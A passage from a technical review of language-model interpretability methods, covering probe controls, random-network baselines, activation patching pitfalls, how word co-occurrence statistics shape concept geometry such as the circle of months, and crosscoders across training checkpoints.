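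A high control score may come from the hidden states rather than the probe. The method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74 percent on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. A likely reason for the high score is that when hidden states clearly identify each word, any labelling of words is easier to learn, including a random one.

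A probe can't rely on memorised answers for the test elements if every sentence about them is held out of its training data. A stricter test holds out a whole category, such as the noble gases or a row of the periodic table. A probe trained on manganese and cobalt could place iron between them because the three words occur in similar texts. Holding out the whole row removes these neighbours from the training data.

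### Labels that go together with something simpler

Tests with shuffled labels and held-out elements can't rule out that a probe is detecting a simpler property that correlates with the label. Every element after uranium is radioactive, and all but two of their names end in "-ium". A probe that detects either property will do better than chance on atomic number, even for elements it has never seen. A probe that seems to compare two materials may only detect which of two numbers in the text is larger. This problem also arises with physical laws.

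A good control keeps the simpler property that a probe might be detecting and breaks the link to the concept. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning, copied into another run, will lead the model to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore also trained probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed this control, so they detect more than position.

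Another option is to subtract the simpler property from the hidden states, but linear subtraction can leave information that a nonlinear probe can still recover. In *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, Steier (2026) studied neural networks that predict the properties of molecules from their atoms. These are neither language models nor transformers trained on simulations, but the lesson applies to any probe. Many molecular properties depend on both composition (which atoms the molecule contains) and how the atoms are arranged. To isolate the arrangement, Steier used linear regression to predict the hidden states from composition and kept only the residuals. Steier then checked the result by probing the residuals for average atomic mass, which depends on composition alone. Ridge regression gave an R² of about 0, as expected if composition had been removed. Probes built from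 decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the entries of the hidden state, gave an R² between 0.68 and 0.95.

The trees succeeded because linear regression removes only straight-line relationships. In an invented example, one entry of the hidden state is 2, 4, 8 or 16 for molecules with one, two, three or four carbon atoms. The best straight line predicts 0.6, 5.2, 9.8 and 14.4, which leaves 1.4, −1.2, −1.8 and 1.6. The best line through these leftovers is flat, so a linear probe finds nothing. But the four leftovers are all different, so a tree can recover the number of carbon atoms with a few yes-or-no questions.

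Comparing matched pairs avoids the problem. Steier took pairs of isomers, molecules made of the same atoms in different arrangements, and trained a linear classifier to pick the one with the larger gap between two electron energy levels. Using the leftovers from the best network, the classifier was right for 94.6 percent of pairs. A classifier that used only composition did no better than chance, because both molecules in a pair have the same composition.

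### Untrained networks as a baseline

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. Parts of the salmon's brain seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested a great many small regions without correcting for how many would pass the test by chance.

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks has the same problem. They collect studies in which a method gave a plausible explanation of a network with random weights, and their list covers most of the field:

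- saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter
- probes
- sparse autoencoders
- searches for circuits, the small sets of components behind a behaviour
- causal abstraction, which uses interventions to match parts of a network to the steps of an algorithm

Their remedy is a statistical test. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, and compute

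p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random copies match the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

The researchers tried the test on three probing tasks. In BERT, an early text-trained transformer from Google, probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. The third task, the closest to a technical concept, was predicting the latitude and longitude of places from the small open model Pythia-160m. Here the researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38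 by the end of the network. The trained layers did somewhat better, and by the final layers the difference was far too large to be due to chance. Much of the location information in this model is therefore already in the embedding table.

Random networks do so well because they transform their input consistently. The same token always enters as the same vector, and random layers preserve much of the difference between two tokens. If a trained network does no better than a random one, the information may still be present, but the trained layers have added little to it. For atomic number, comparison with a fully random network would show whether training matters at all, and comparison with a network that has trained embeddings and random layers would show whether the trained layers contribute anything.

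Sparse autoencoders need the same comparison. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. They then had a language model describe each feature and tested whether the description picked out the tokens that activate it. The scores were often similar for trained and random networks, but features in random networks tended to respond to one token or a few at every layer, while features in the later layers of trained networks were less tied to particular tokens. A feature that responds to "iron", "Fe" and "element 26" is therefore much better evidence of a concept than one that responds only to "iron".

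Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values and left the language model unchanged. On Google's Gemma-2-2B, these partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for a fully trained one, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing facts by editing features. The researchers also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Three of four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71 percent of the variation in the data but found only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. This suggests that autoencoders may miss rarely mentioned concepts, such as the element hafnium.

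A feature with a clear label, such as "metals", can also miss many examples of what the label describes. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested for this by having a language model write new passages similar to the ones that activate a feature. Most of the 1,347 features with high interpretability scores responded to more than half of the new passages, but 82 did not.

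### Steering, ablation and activation patching

None of these controls can show whether the model uses what it encodes. For that, researchers intervene, mainly in three ways.

Steering adds a multiple α of a direction v to the hidden state:

h′ = h + αv

The steering direction can come from a probe, a sparse autoencoder feature or the difference between the average hidden states of two groups of texts. For the invented probe with weights (0.8, 0.4), adding (1, 0.5) to a hidden state raises the predicted atomic number by 1. If the model uses the atomic number in this form, adding that vector to the hidden state for carbon should make the model treat carbon as nitrogen.

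Ablation removes something. Researchers can set a component's output to zero, or replace it with its average over many texts. To remove only a direction v of length 1, they subtract the hidden state's component along it:

h′ = h − (v · h)v

If a model fails at questions about atomic number after a direction is removed from its hidden states, it may have needed that direction to answer them, or for something more basic, such as recognising that the text is in English. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends patching for this reason, because it copies a hidden state from one run into another, so that only the difference between two prompts changes.

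Take the prompts "Iron has atomic number" and "Cobalt has atomic number", and assume that each element's name is a single token. Researchers run the cobalt prompt and save its hidden states. They then run the iron prompt, but at one layer and one token they overwrite the hidden state with the one from the cobalt run. The measure is the model's score for "27" minus its score for "26". If this is −4 for the iron prompt, +5 for the cobalt prompt and +3.2 for the patched run, the patch has produced 7.2/9, or 80 percent, of the full effect. What the outcome shows depends on the place:

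| Where the patch goes | What the model does | What this shows |
|---|---|---|
| Element's name, first layers | Answers 27 | Very little, because this is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt |
| Element's name, late layer | Still answers 26 | The model no longer needs this position, probably because attention has already copied the information to later tokens |
| "number", middle layer | Answers 27 | Information that distinguishes cobalt from iron has arrived at this position and is enough to change the answer |
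| Anywhere | "26" becomes less likely, but "27" doesn't become more likely | The patch damaged the run without transferring the answer |

Patching every position in a layer at once always gives exactly the cobalt answer, because everything after that layer depends only on those states. This test is therefore useful for checking the code, but it provides no evidence about the model.

None of these outcomes is specific to atomic number. Cobalt's hidden state may also encode its symbol and the colour of its pigments, and a whole-state patch copies everything. To test the number alone, researchers patch only along the probe's direction v, scaled to length 1:

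h′ = h_iron + (v · (h_cobalt − h_iron))v

They then repeat the patch on a prompt that asks for the chemical symbol. If the number changes to 27 while the symbol stays Fe, the direction encodes the atomic number separately from the element's identity. If the symbol also changes to Co, the direction encodes the element's identity, and the number changes with it.

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that changing the prompts and measure could lead to different conclusions about the same model.

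### Why a successful intervention can mislead

One problem with steering is that it can produce a hidden state unlike that of any real element. With the invented probe, adding (1, 0.5) moves carbon's hidden state from (−1, −1) to (0, −0.5), and the probe now predicts 7.3, close to nitrogen's 7. But nitrogen's hidden state is (−1, 1), and no element has one near (0, −0.5). The model's behavior on such a state may not reflect how it handles real elements.

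Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that interventions commonly push hidden states outside their normal range. They found this with three popular methods, including patches based on average differences between groups. For example, if normal states lie within a circle of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. The risk is especially great for concepts encoded along a curve, such as the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. An unusual state is harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part. It is more worrying if the state activates a normally inactive part of the network and happens to produce the predicted output.

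Researchers can check for unusual states by measuring how far a patched state is from the average, relative to how much normal states vary in each direction. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, flags any state with a distance above 2 by default. That threshold is sensible for a single number but far too low for a long vector, because an ordinary state with 768 entries has a distance of about 28. Researchers can set a safer threshold using the distances of unpatched states.

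A patch can also change the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose that the hidden states for iron and cobalt differ only in their first entry, by 1, and that later layers read only the second entry. The model doesn't use the difference, so copying cobalt's whole state into the iron run doesn't change the output. Patching only along the diagonal direction v = (0.71, 0.71) does. The dot product of the difference (1, 0) with v is 0.71, so the patch adds 0.71v, or about (0.5, 0.5). The second entry rises by 0.5 and the output moves towards cobalt, even though the second entry was the same in both original runs.

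Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) and found a real case in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the task. The risk is greatest when researchers train the direction to change the output as much as possible, because training will favour the combinations that produce the illusion. Makelov and colleagues considered the residual stream less prone to it than the inside of an MLP.

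More recent results suggest that the same caution applies to the residual stream. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares learned directions there with whole-state patches, which involve no training and so show what the network itself produces. In one small model judging a film review, patching along a learned direction in the last hidden state moved the answer three times as far as patching the whole state. Earlier in the network, some learned directions changed the output at places where a whole-state patch had no significant effect. Most of the excess disappeared after changing only the training objective, so that directions were trained to match the whole-state effect instead of producing the largest possible one. A larger effect from a learned direction is therefore not stronger evidence that the model uses the concept.

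### Why a failed intervention proves little

A model may have several copies of the same information. If two attention heads both carry "iron" to the end of the sentence and either is enough, removing only one changes nothing. To see an effect, researchers would have to remove both at once, which requires knowing that both exist. An intervention may also have no effect because researchers made it after the model had already read the information, or along a slightly wrong direction.

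When one part of the network is removed, other parts can also seem to take over its role. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) removed single attention layers from a language model and saw another layer compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite compensation of about 70 percent, which would leave only about 30 percent of the removed part's effect visible.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that nothing takes over for a deleted neuron. Suppose neuron A adds 10 to the score of the right answer, and a later neuron B always subtracts 0.6 times whatever A adds. Together they add 4. Deleting A removes both the 10 and B's −6, so the score falls by only 4. B appears to have compensated for the loss, but it followed the same rule throughout.

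Ahmad and colleagues tested this by weakening a signal in steps instead of deleting it. A backup should switch on only when the signal falls below some level, whereas a counterweight like B should change in proportion to the signal. They examined 81 downstream components in four language models that were judging whether statements were true. Of the 68 components that responded in proportion, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. The selection favoured components whose output was visibly related to truth or falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Either a backup or a counterweight can make the effect of ablation small even when the part removed contributes a lot.

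### A scale of evidence

These tests can be ranked roughly by strength into four levels, which are close to the criteria in an oscillator study discussed later.

| Level | Evidence | Example for atomic number |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decodable | A stated method recovers the concept from hidden states | A probe predicts the atomic number from the state at the element's name |
| 2. Beats controls | The result holds for held-out categories and beats shuffled labels, untrained networks and simpler explanations | The probe works on a row of the periodic table that it never saw, and does worse when the layers are random |
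| 3. Predicts performance | The model does better where it encodes the concept better | The model's wrong answers are mostly about elements for which the probe is also wrong |
| 4. Changes the output as the concept predicts | Changing the encoded value changes the answer by the right amount and leaves unrelated answers alone | Raising the number by 1 turns 26 into 27, raising it by 2 gives 28, and the symbol stays Fe |

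Level 3 still shows only a correlation. Elements that appear often in text may have both clearer encodings and more correct answers, without one causing the other. Level 4 is the strongest, provided that the patched states stay within their normal range and patching a learned direction has no larger effect than patching the whole state. Testing a law at this level also requires changing more than one quantity. If a model uses Newton's second law, doubling the encoded force should double the predicted acceleration, and doubling the encoded mass should halve it.

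A model can meet a higher level without meeting a lower one, as the object-counting vision models did in their middle layers.

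## How word statistics shape the arrangement of concepts

Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the months of the year in a circle, although the training loss has no term that rewards circles. The circle may come from the training text, where neighboring months appear together more often than distant ones. January, for example, appears near February more often than near July. A model could learn the cycle of the year just from which words tend to occur together.

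Researchers have proved, under certain assumptions, that word statistics shape the arrangement of concepts in word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector whatever the sentence. For transformers, they have mostly compared the predicted shapes with the ones they find in hidden states, which is weaker evidence.

### Word embeddings as a compressed table

The best-known word embedding method, word2vec, dates from 2013. Training adjusts the vectors so that words that occur near each other have a large dot product and randomly paired words have a small one. Let P_i be the frequency of word i, and P_ij the frequency with which i and j occur within a few words of each other. If writers chose every word independently, P_ij would equal P_i P_j. The normalised co-occurrence matrix M measures how far real text departs from this:

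M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j))

The entry is 0 if two words occur together as often as they would if they were independent, 1 if they occur together three times as often as that, and −2 if they never occur together.

Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that word2vec with unlimited dimensions would make the dot product of two word vectors equal to log(P_ij / P_i P_j), apart from adjustments for how the method samples word pairs. M_ij is close to this logarithm. But real embeddings have a few hundred dimensions for tens of thousands of words, so their dot products can't match every entry. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out which compromise training reaches. They replaced the loss with a polynomial that is accurate while the dot products are small, and weighted the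 word pairs so that very frequent words don't dominate. Apart from constants, the loss is then

Σ (w_i · w_j − M_ij)²

where w_i is the vector for word i and the sum runs over all pairs. Embeddings trained on Wikipedia with this simpler loss closely matched those from word2vec, both in the features they learned and in their test scores.

The vectors that minimise this sum come from the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a list v, with one number per word, that M only rescales, so Mv = λv. The factor λ is its eigenvalue, and a large eigenvalue means the pattern in v accounts for much of the matrix. An embedding with d dimensions keeps the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and the entry of word i along one of them is √λ · v(i). The leading eigenvectors and their eigenvalues therefore determine the embedding up to a rotation.

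### Materials science from word counts

Statistics about which words occur together can capture a lot of technical knowledge. Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, trained word2vec on about 3.3 million scientific abstracts published between 1922 and 2018. The method treats chemical formulas as strings with no chemical meaning, yet the five materials with vectors most similar to that of LiCoO2, a common battery cathode, were all lithium-ion cathodes. Subtracting the vector for "NiFe" from that for "ferromagnetic" and adding "IrMn" gave a vector near "antiferromagnetic", which correctly describes IrMn. Analogies like this worked about half the time. A two-dimensional plot of the vectors for the chemical elements also reflected their positions in the periodic table.

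The researchers then used the embeddings to look for thermoelectric materials, which turn differences in temperature into electricity. They took 7,663 compounds that no abstract in the collection had mentioned alongside a thermoelectric keyword, and ranked them by the dot product of their vectors with the vector for "thermoelectric". They compared the compounds' computed power factors, which are one component of thermoelectric performance. The average for the top ten was 2.4 times that of known thermoelectrics and 3.6 times that of all the candidates.

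They also trained embeddings only on older abstracts, with cutoff years from 2001 to 2018, and compared the predictions with later research. Within five years, scientists were on average eight times as likely to have studied the thermoelectric properties of a top 50 prediction as those of a random material from the rest. One of the top five predictions from the abstracts before 2009 was CuGaTe2, which a research group reported as a thermoelectric in 2012 and which was among the best known in 2019. The eightfold figure probably somewhat overstates the quality of the predictions, because it measures what scientists chose to study, and they may have followed the same associations as the embeddings. The computed power factors don't depend on what scientists chose to study, but they are rough. For 83 materials with laboratory measurements, their rank correlation with the measured power factors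 was only 0.31, compared with 0.59 for the embeddings.

The predictions came from indirect links, so no abstract had to connect a compound to its predicted application. CsAgGa2Se4, for example, was likely to appear near "chalcogenide", "band gap" and "optoelectronic", and these words are also associated with "thermoelectric".

### Why the months form a circle

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains the circle of months with one assumption about the text: how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends only on how many months apart they are, d. Each entry in the matrix of these co-occurrence statistics is then C(d). The matrix has translation symmetry, meaning that it stays the same when every month is moved forward by one.

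Take invented values of 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 for months that are 0 to 6 apart. The row for January, from January to December, is

6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5

The row for February has the same numbers moved one place to the right, with the last one wrapping round to the front. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are waves. To see this, number the months m = 0 to 11, take a cosine wave with k cycles per year, and multiply it by the matrix. The result for month m is

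Σ C(d) cos(2πk(m + d)/12) = [Σ C(d) cos(2πkd/12)] × cos(2πkm/12)

with d running from −5 to 6. Expanding the cosine on the left also gives sine terms, but these cancel because C is the same for d months ahead and d months back. The wave comes out as the same wave multiplied by the bracket, so it is an eigenvector and the bracket is its eigenvalue. A sine wave with k cycles has the same eigenvalue. None of this depends on the particular values of C, which only determine how large each wave is.

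For one cycle per year, the eigenvalue is

6 + 2(5 × 0.866 + 4 × 0.5 + 3 × 0 − 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.866) = 14.9

The other eigenvalues follow in the same way.

| Cycles per year | Eigenvalue | Number of eigenvectors | Effect on the months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 1 | Gives all twelve the same value |
| 1 | 14.9 | 2 | Places them on a circle of radius 1.58 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | None |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | Adds a smaller pattern of radius 0.58 |
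| 4 | 0 | 2 | None |
| 5 | 1.1 | 2 | Adds a smaller pattern of radius 0.42 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | None |

The wave with zero cycles represents what the months have in common, and subtracting their average vector removes it. Of the variation that remains, the pair with one cycle per year accounts for 83 percent. Its cosine and sine give month m the coordinates

1.58 × (cos 30m°, sin 30m°)

These are twelve points on a circle, 30 degrees apart and in calendar order.

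Real months follow the assumption fairly well. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) replaced each co-occurrence value in a sample of Wikipedia with the average for all pairs of months the same distance apart. These averages explained 87 percent of the variation in the original values. Co-occurrence declines with distance in a way that is closer to exponential than to the straight line in the example. With an exponential decline, the waves with two cycles per year have the second-largest eigenvalue once the mean is removed, and they bend the circle into a saddle. The positions that Storan and colleagues predicted from the two slowest pairs of waves had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the actual word embeddings, compared with 0.35 when the month labels were shuffled.

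The proof also assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but the Wikipedia matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. Karkada and colleagues give a version of the argument that allows for this. In practice, the theory correctly predicts the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves, but usually not their absolute sizes.

### Years and maps

Years don't wrap round, so a wave no longer has to complete a whole number of cycles. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with the gap between two years, the slowest wave is low for early years and high for late ones. The next is high in the middle and low at both ends. Plotting one against the other gives a horseshoe, with the earliest and latest years at its tips. Faster, smaller waves add ripples to the curve. Word embeddings for the years 1700 to 2020, trained on Wikipedia, follow the predicted curves closely, apart from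 kinks at the two world wars, which so many articles discuss that the war years don't fit the pattern of the other years.

The character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku has similar ripples, but co-occurrence can't directly explain that curve because the count seldom appears in the text as a word.

The waves also explain why a linear probe can recover a year from a point on a curve. A weighted sum of enough sine waves approximates a straight line, and the probe's weights can produce that sum. Karkada and colleagues prove that the squared error of the best such probe shrinks at least as fast as 1/r when the probe can use the r largest components. For places on a map, which have two coordinates, the guaranteed rate is slower, 1/√r.

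Places are unevenly spaced, so the eigenvectors of their co-occurrence matrix have no simple formula. For the 48 contiguous US states, the researchers assumed that co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance and computed the eigenvectors numerically. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the map, and word embeddings show much the same patterns.

However, gradual variation over a map is probably not the main reason probes find coordinates in language models. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes on Meta's Llama-2 models with the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures. In the largest model, the probes predicted latitude and longitude with an R² of 0.91 and year of death with 0.84. They took this as evidence that the models learn more than superficial statistics.

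Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with fixed word embeddings of the same names, averaging the vectors when a name had several words. This gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death. Part of the problem was that names are ambiguous. Fixed vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, did much better:

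| Vectors | R², latitude and longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 and 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.79 and 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 and 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

The article vectors predict years of death about as well as Llama-2-7B does. Llama is clearly more precise on places, though simply guessing the average coordinates of each place's country would give an R² of about 0.96. Within countries, Llama's predictions correlated only weakly with the true positions (0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude). When Barenholtz left whole continents out of the probes' training data, the probes were less accurate on those continents than a guess of the average location, whichever vectors they used.

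Gurnee and Tegmark had anticipated part of this objection. A probe could learn one coordinate for each country without distinguishing places within it, so they tested probes on countries excluded from training. For the largest model, average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5, so some information about relative position carried over. Together, the studies suggest that Llama encodes mainly which region a place belongs to, plus a little about where in the region it lies. Word associations could account for most of that, because places in one country share a language, a currency and institutions, so texts about them share vocabulary. Barenholtz therefore recommends fixed embeddings as a standard baseline for probes.

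### The circle without the month pairs

Karkada and colleagues also tested what happens to the months when the co-occurrences behind the derivation are gone. They describe the test as removing all sentences in which two months occur together. In the experiment itself they left the text alone and edited the matrix, setting all 144 entries for pairs of months to 0, as if months occurred together only by chance. This is a cleaner change than deleting sentences, which would also have weakened the months' links to other words. They then computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products nearly matched the entries that the researchers had erased. (They left "May" out of the analysis because it is also a verb.)

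Their explanation is that many other words have a season. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Suppose each seasonal word i has a favourite time of year t_i, and at time t its probability is

P(i | t) = P_i (1 + g(t − t_i))

where g is highest at 0 and averages zero over the year. If the time of year is the only thing that links two words, averaging over all times gives

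P_ij = P_i P_j (1 + K(t_i − t_j))

Here K is the average of g(u) × g(u + t_i − t_j) over the year. Co-occurrence depends only on the gap between two words' seasons, so the symmetry assumed earlier follows from a simpler assumption. The time of year is a latent variable, meaning that it influences which words appear but need not be mentioned itself.

Suppose the invented example had 1,200 seasonal words, including the months, with 100 for each time of year and the same co-occurrence values as before. Every eigenvalue becomes a hundred times larger, so the one for the circle rises from 14.9 to 1,493. January's position now depends on its links to all 1,200 words, of which only 12 are months. Erasing those 12 links shrinks the circle of months by about 1 percent.

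The circle depends on the limited number of dimensions. With as many dimensions as words, the dot products could reproduce the edited matrix exactly, including its zeros, and the circle would disappear. With 1,000 dimensions, they can capture only strong patterns that involve many words. Transformers also compress heavily. Google's Gemma 2 2B has hidden states with 2,304 entries for a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

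A smaller test supports the explanation. The researchers recovered the circle using only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, with the month pairs still erased. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in the wrong order. The same mechanism could explain how word2vec placed CsAgGa2Se4 near "thermoelectric" even though no abstract mentioned both. For the same reason, deleting direct statements of a technical relation from the training data may not be enough to keep a model from learning it.

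### How far the results carry over to transformers

In Gemma 2 2B, the months form a circle and the years an open, rippled curve, much as the theory predicts. Karkada and colleagues show this agreement in plots but don't quantify it. Some results visibly depart from the theory. Gemma splits years into digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar hidden states even though they are at least a century apart. For US states, the largest component separated one-token names from two-token names such as "New York", and the researchers left it out of the comparison.

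Context also affects the arrangement. When the prompt is only the name of a month, "May" stays off the circle in every layer, but when the prompt is "The month of the year is May", it moves towards its proper place over successive layers. A word embedding can't do this because it has one vector for both meanings of "May", and the theory doesn't describe how a transformer does it.

Storan and colleagues extended the theory to other symmetries and tested it on a more technical subject, astronomy. Berdnikov and Liokumovich had found that language models arrange stars and other celestial objects on a sphere. If co-occurrence depends only on how far apart two objects are in the sky, the eigenvectors should be spherical harmonics, the sphere's equivalent of sine waves. These come in groups of 3, 5, 7 and so on. In five of the seven models, the largest components of the hidden states followed this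 pattern. Word embeddings made from just four old astronomy books gave a much rougher version of the sky, with an average cosine similarity of 0.55 to the true positions.

Some evidence also suggests why transformers inherit these shapes. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) averaged the attention weights between each pair of token types over a large body of text. With these averages and the models' weights, they could predict how a token's average hidden state changes from layer to layer in models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B. Average attention correlates strongly with co-occurrence, but predictions made from co-occurrence were worse. Word statistics therefore seem to influence a transformer's hidden states partly through the behavior its attention heads have learned.

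A few studies test the idea in networks small enough to control. The toy model of superposition described earlier had independent features, but words in real text are correlated. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress lists of the words in passages of internet text, and found clusters of related words and cyclical arrangements. Which arrangement appears depends on how the words are correlated. *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?* (2026) covers transformers and other networks with up to 1.7 million parameters, trained on paths through artificial graphs. Whether a geometry appeared depended on the shape of the graph, and the geometry collapsed for a star graph, in which several arms meet at a central point. The arms of a star are interchangeable, so symmetry alone isn't enough to produce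 a geometry, and the data also have to make some items closer to each other than others.

No one has yet derived the geometry of concepts from the training of a full transformer. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, call this a challenge for the whole field.

### Technical concepts without a natural distance

How often texts mention two months, years or places together depends on the distance between them. Some other technical concepts have a comparable structure. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) shows that yes-or-no attributes, such as singular or plural, produce the parallelograms behind word analogies. Nava and Wyart study nested categories using WordNet, a database that records, for example, that an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. Words closer together in this tree co-occur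 more often. From this they prove that the leading eigenvectors separate broad branches, such as plants and animals, before finer ones, such as birds and fish. The rows of the final matrix in Google's Gemma 2B follow the predicted order much better than they do with shuffled labels. Metals, transition metals and iron form a similar hierarchy.

Nava and Wyart also found that, in their co-occurrence model, the vector difference between "bird" and "animal" is nearly perpendicular to the vector for "animal". Earlier researchers had seen almost the same angles and interpreted them as useful to the language model, but the co-occurrence model has no task to perform. An orderly arrangement of concepts is therefore poor evidence that a transformer uses it.

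Many physical quantities fit the theory less well. Gold melts at 1,064 °C and uranium at 1,132 °C, but texts mention gold far more often with silver, which melts at 962 °C, because both are precious metals. Melting points could still influence the vectors if enough texts state them, but there is no reason to expect a smooth curve with gold next to uranium.

Laws, procedures and definitions are harder still, because the matrix contains only pairs of words and ignores their order. Newton's law F = ma and the false law a = Fm consist of the same symbols. "Add the acid to the water" is standard laboratory advice and "add the water to the acid" can cause an accident, but both give the same co-occurrence counts. Swapping "acids" and "bases" in the common definition "acids donate protons and bases accept them" makes it false without changing which words appear together. A transformer can distinguish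 these sentences because its hidden states depend on word order, but the symmetry argument doesn't predict how it will encode the difference.

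## When concepts form during training and how much exposure they need

A transformer starts with random weights and updates them after each batch of training text. Each update is called a step. To find out when a concept forms, researchers compare checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Many use Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, because each model comes with 154 checkpoints. A Pythia model trains for 143,000 steps of about 2 million tokens each, so it reaches step 1,000 after about 2 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of the total.

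Nearly all of this research concerns grammar, word patterns or general facts such as birthplaces and capitals. The main exception sorts features by academic subject, and its method has serious problems.

### Crosscoders over checkpoints

If a researcher trains a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint, feature 500 at step 1,000 has nothing to do with feature 500 at step 2,000. Using the final checkpoint's autoencoder throughout also works poorly. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tried a similar approach on the final matrix of Pythia-160M, and the dictionary fitted the end of training but failed on early checkpoints.

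A crosscoder, the type of dictionary behind the character-count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, avoids both problems by training on all the checkpoints at once. The same text goes through every checkpoint c, which gives one hidden state h_c per checkpoint for each token. The crosscoder combines these into a single list of feature activations f:

f = σ(Σ_c W_enc,c h_c + b_enc)

It then rebuilds each checkpoint's hidden state from this shared list, using a separate decoder for each checkpoint:

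ĥ_c = W_dec,c f + b_dec,c

Feature i therefore has one activation f_i per token but a different decoder vector d_i,c at every checkpoint. In its simplest form, the loss is

Σ_c ‖h_c − ĥ_c‖² + λ Σ_c Σ_i f_i ‖d_i,c‖

The penalty on an active feature grows with the length, or norm, of its decoder vectors, so the norm tracks how strongly the feature is present. Suppose a feature for metals has activation 1 on "iron", and that at step 512 the model doesn't yet distinguish metals from anything else. A decoder vector of length 0.5 at that checkpoint would add 0.25 to the reconstruction error and 0.5λ to the penalty, so training pushes its length to zero. Suppose that at the final checkpoint, being a metal shifts the hidden state by 2. Leaving the feature out would now add 4 to the reconstruction error. With λ = 0.3, a length of 1.85, just under the true shift, minimizes the total of error and penalty.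 Plotting the norm against the training step shows when the feature formed.

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) checked this reasoning by training linear probes at every checkpoint to predict from the hidden state whether a given feature was active. The probes' error tended to be lower where the norm was higher, with an average correlation of −0.87.

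### The turn near step 1,000

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints of each. Some features are already present before training, as in the random transformers that Heap and colleagues studied. These early features weaken suddenly and recover around step 128, then gradually fade.

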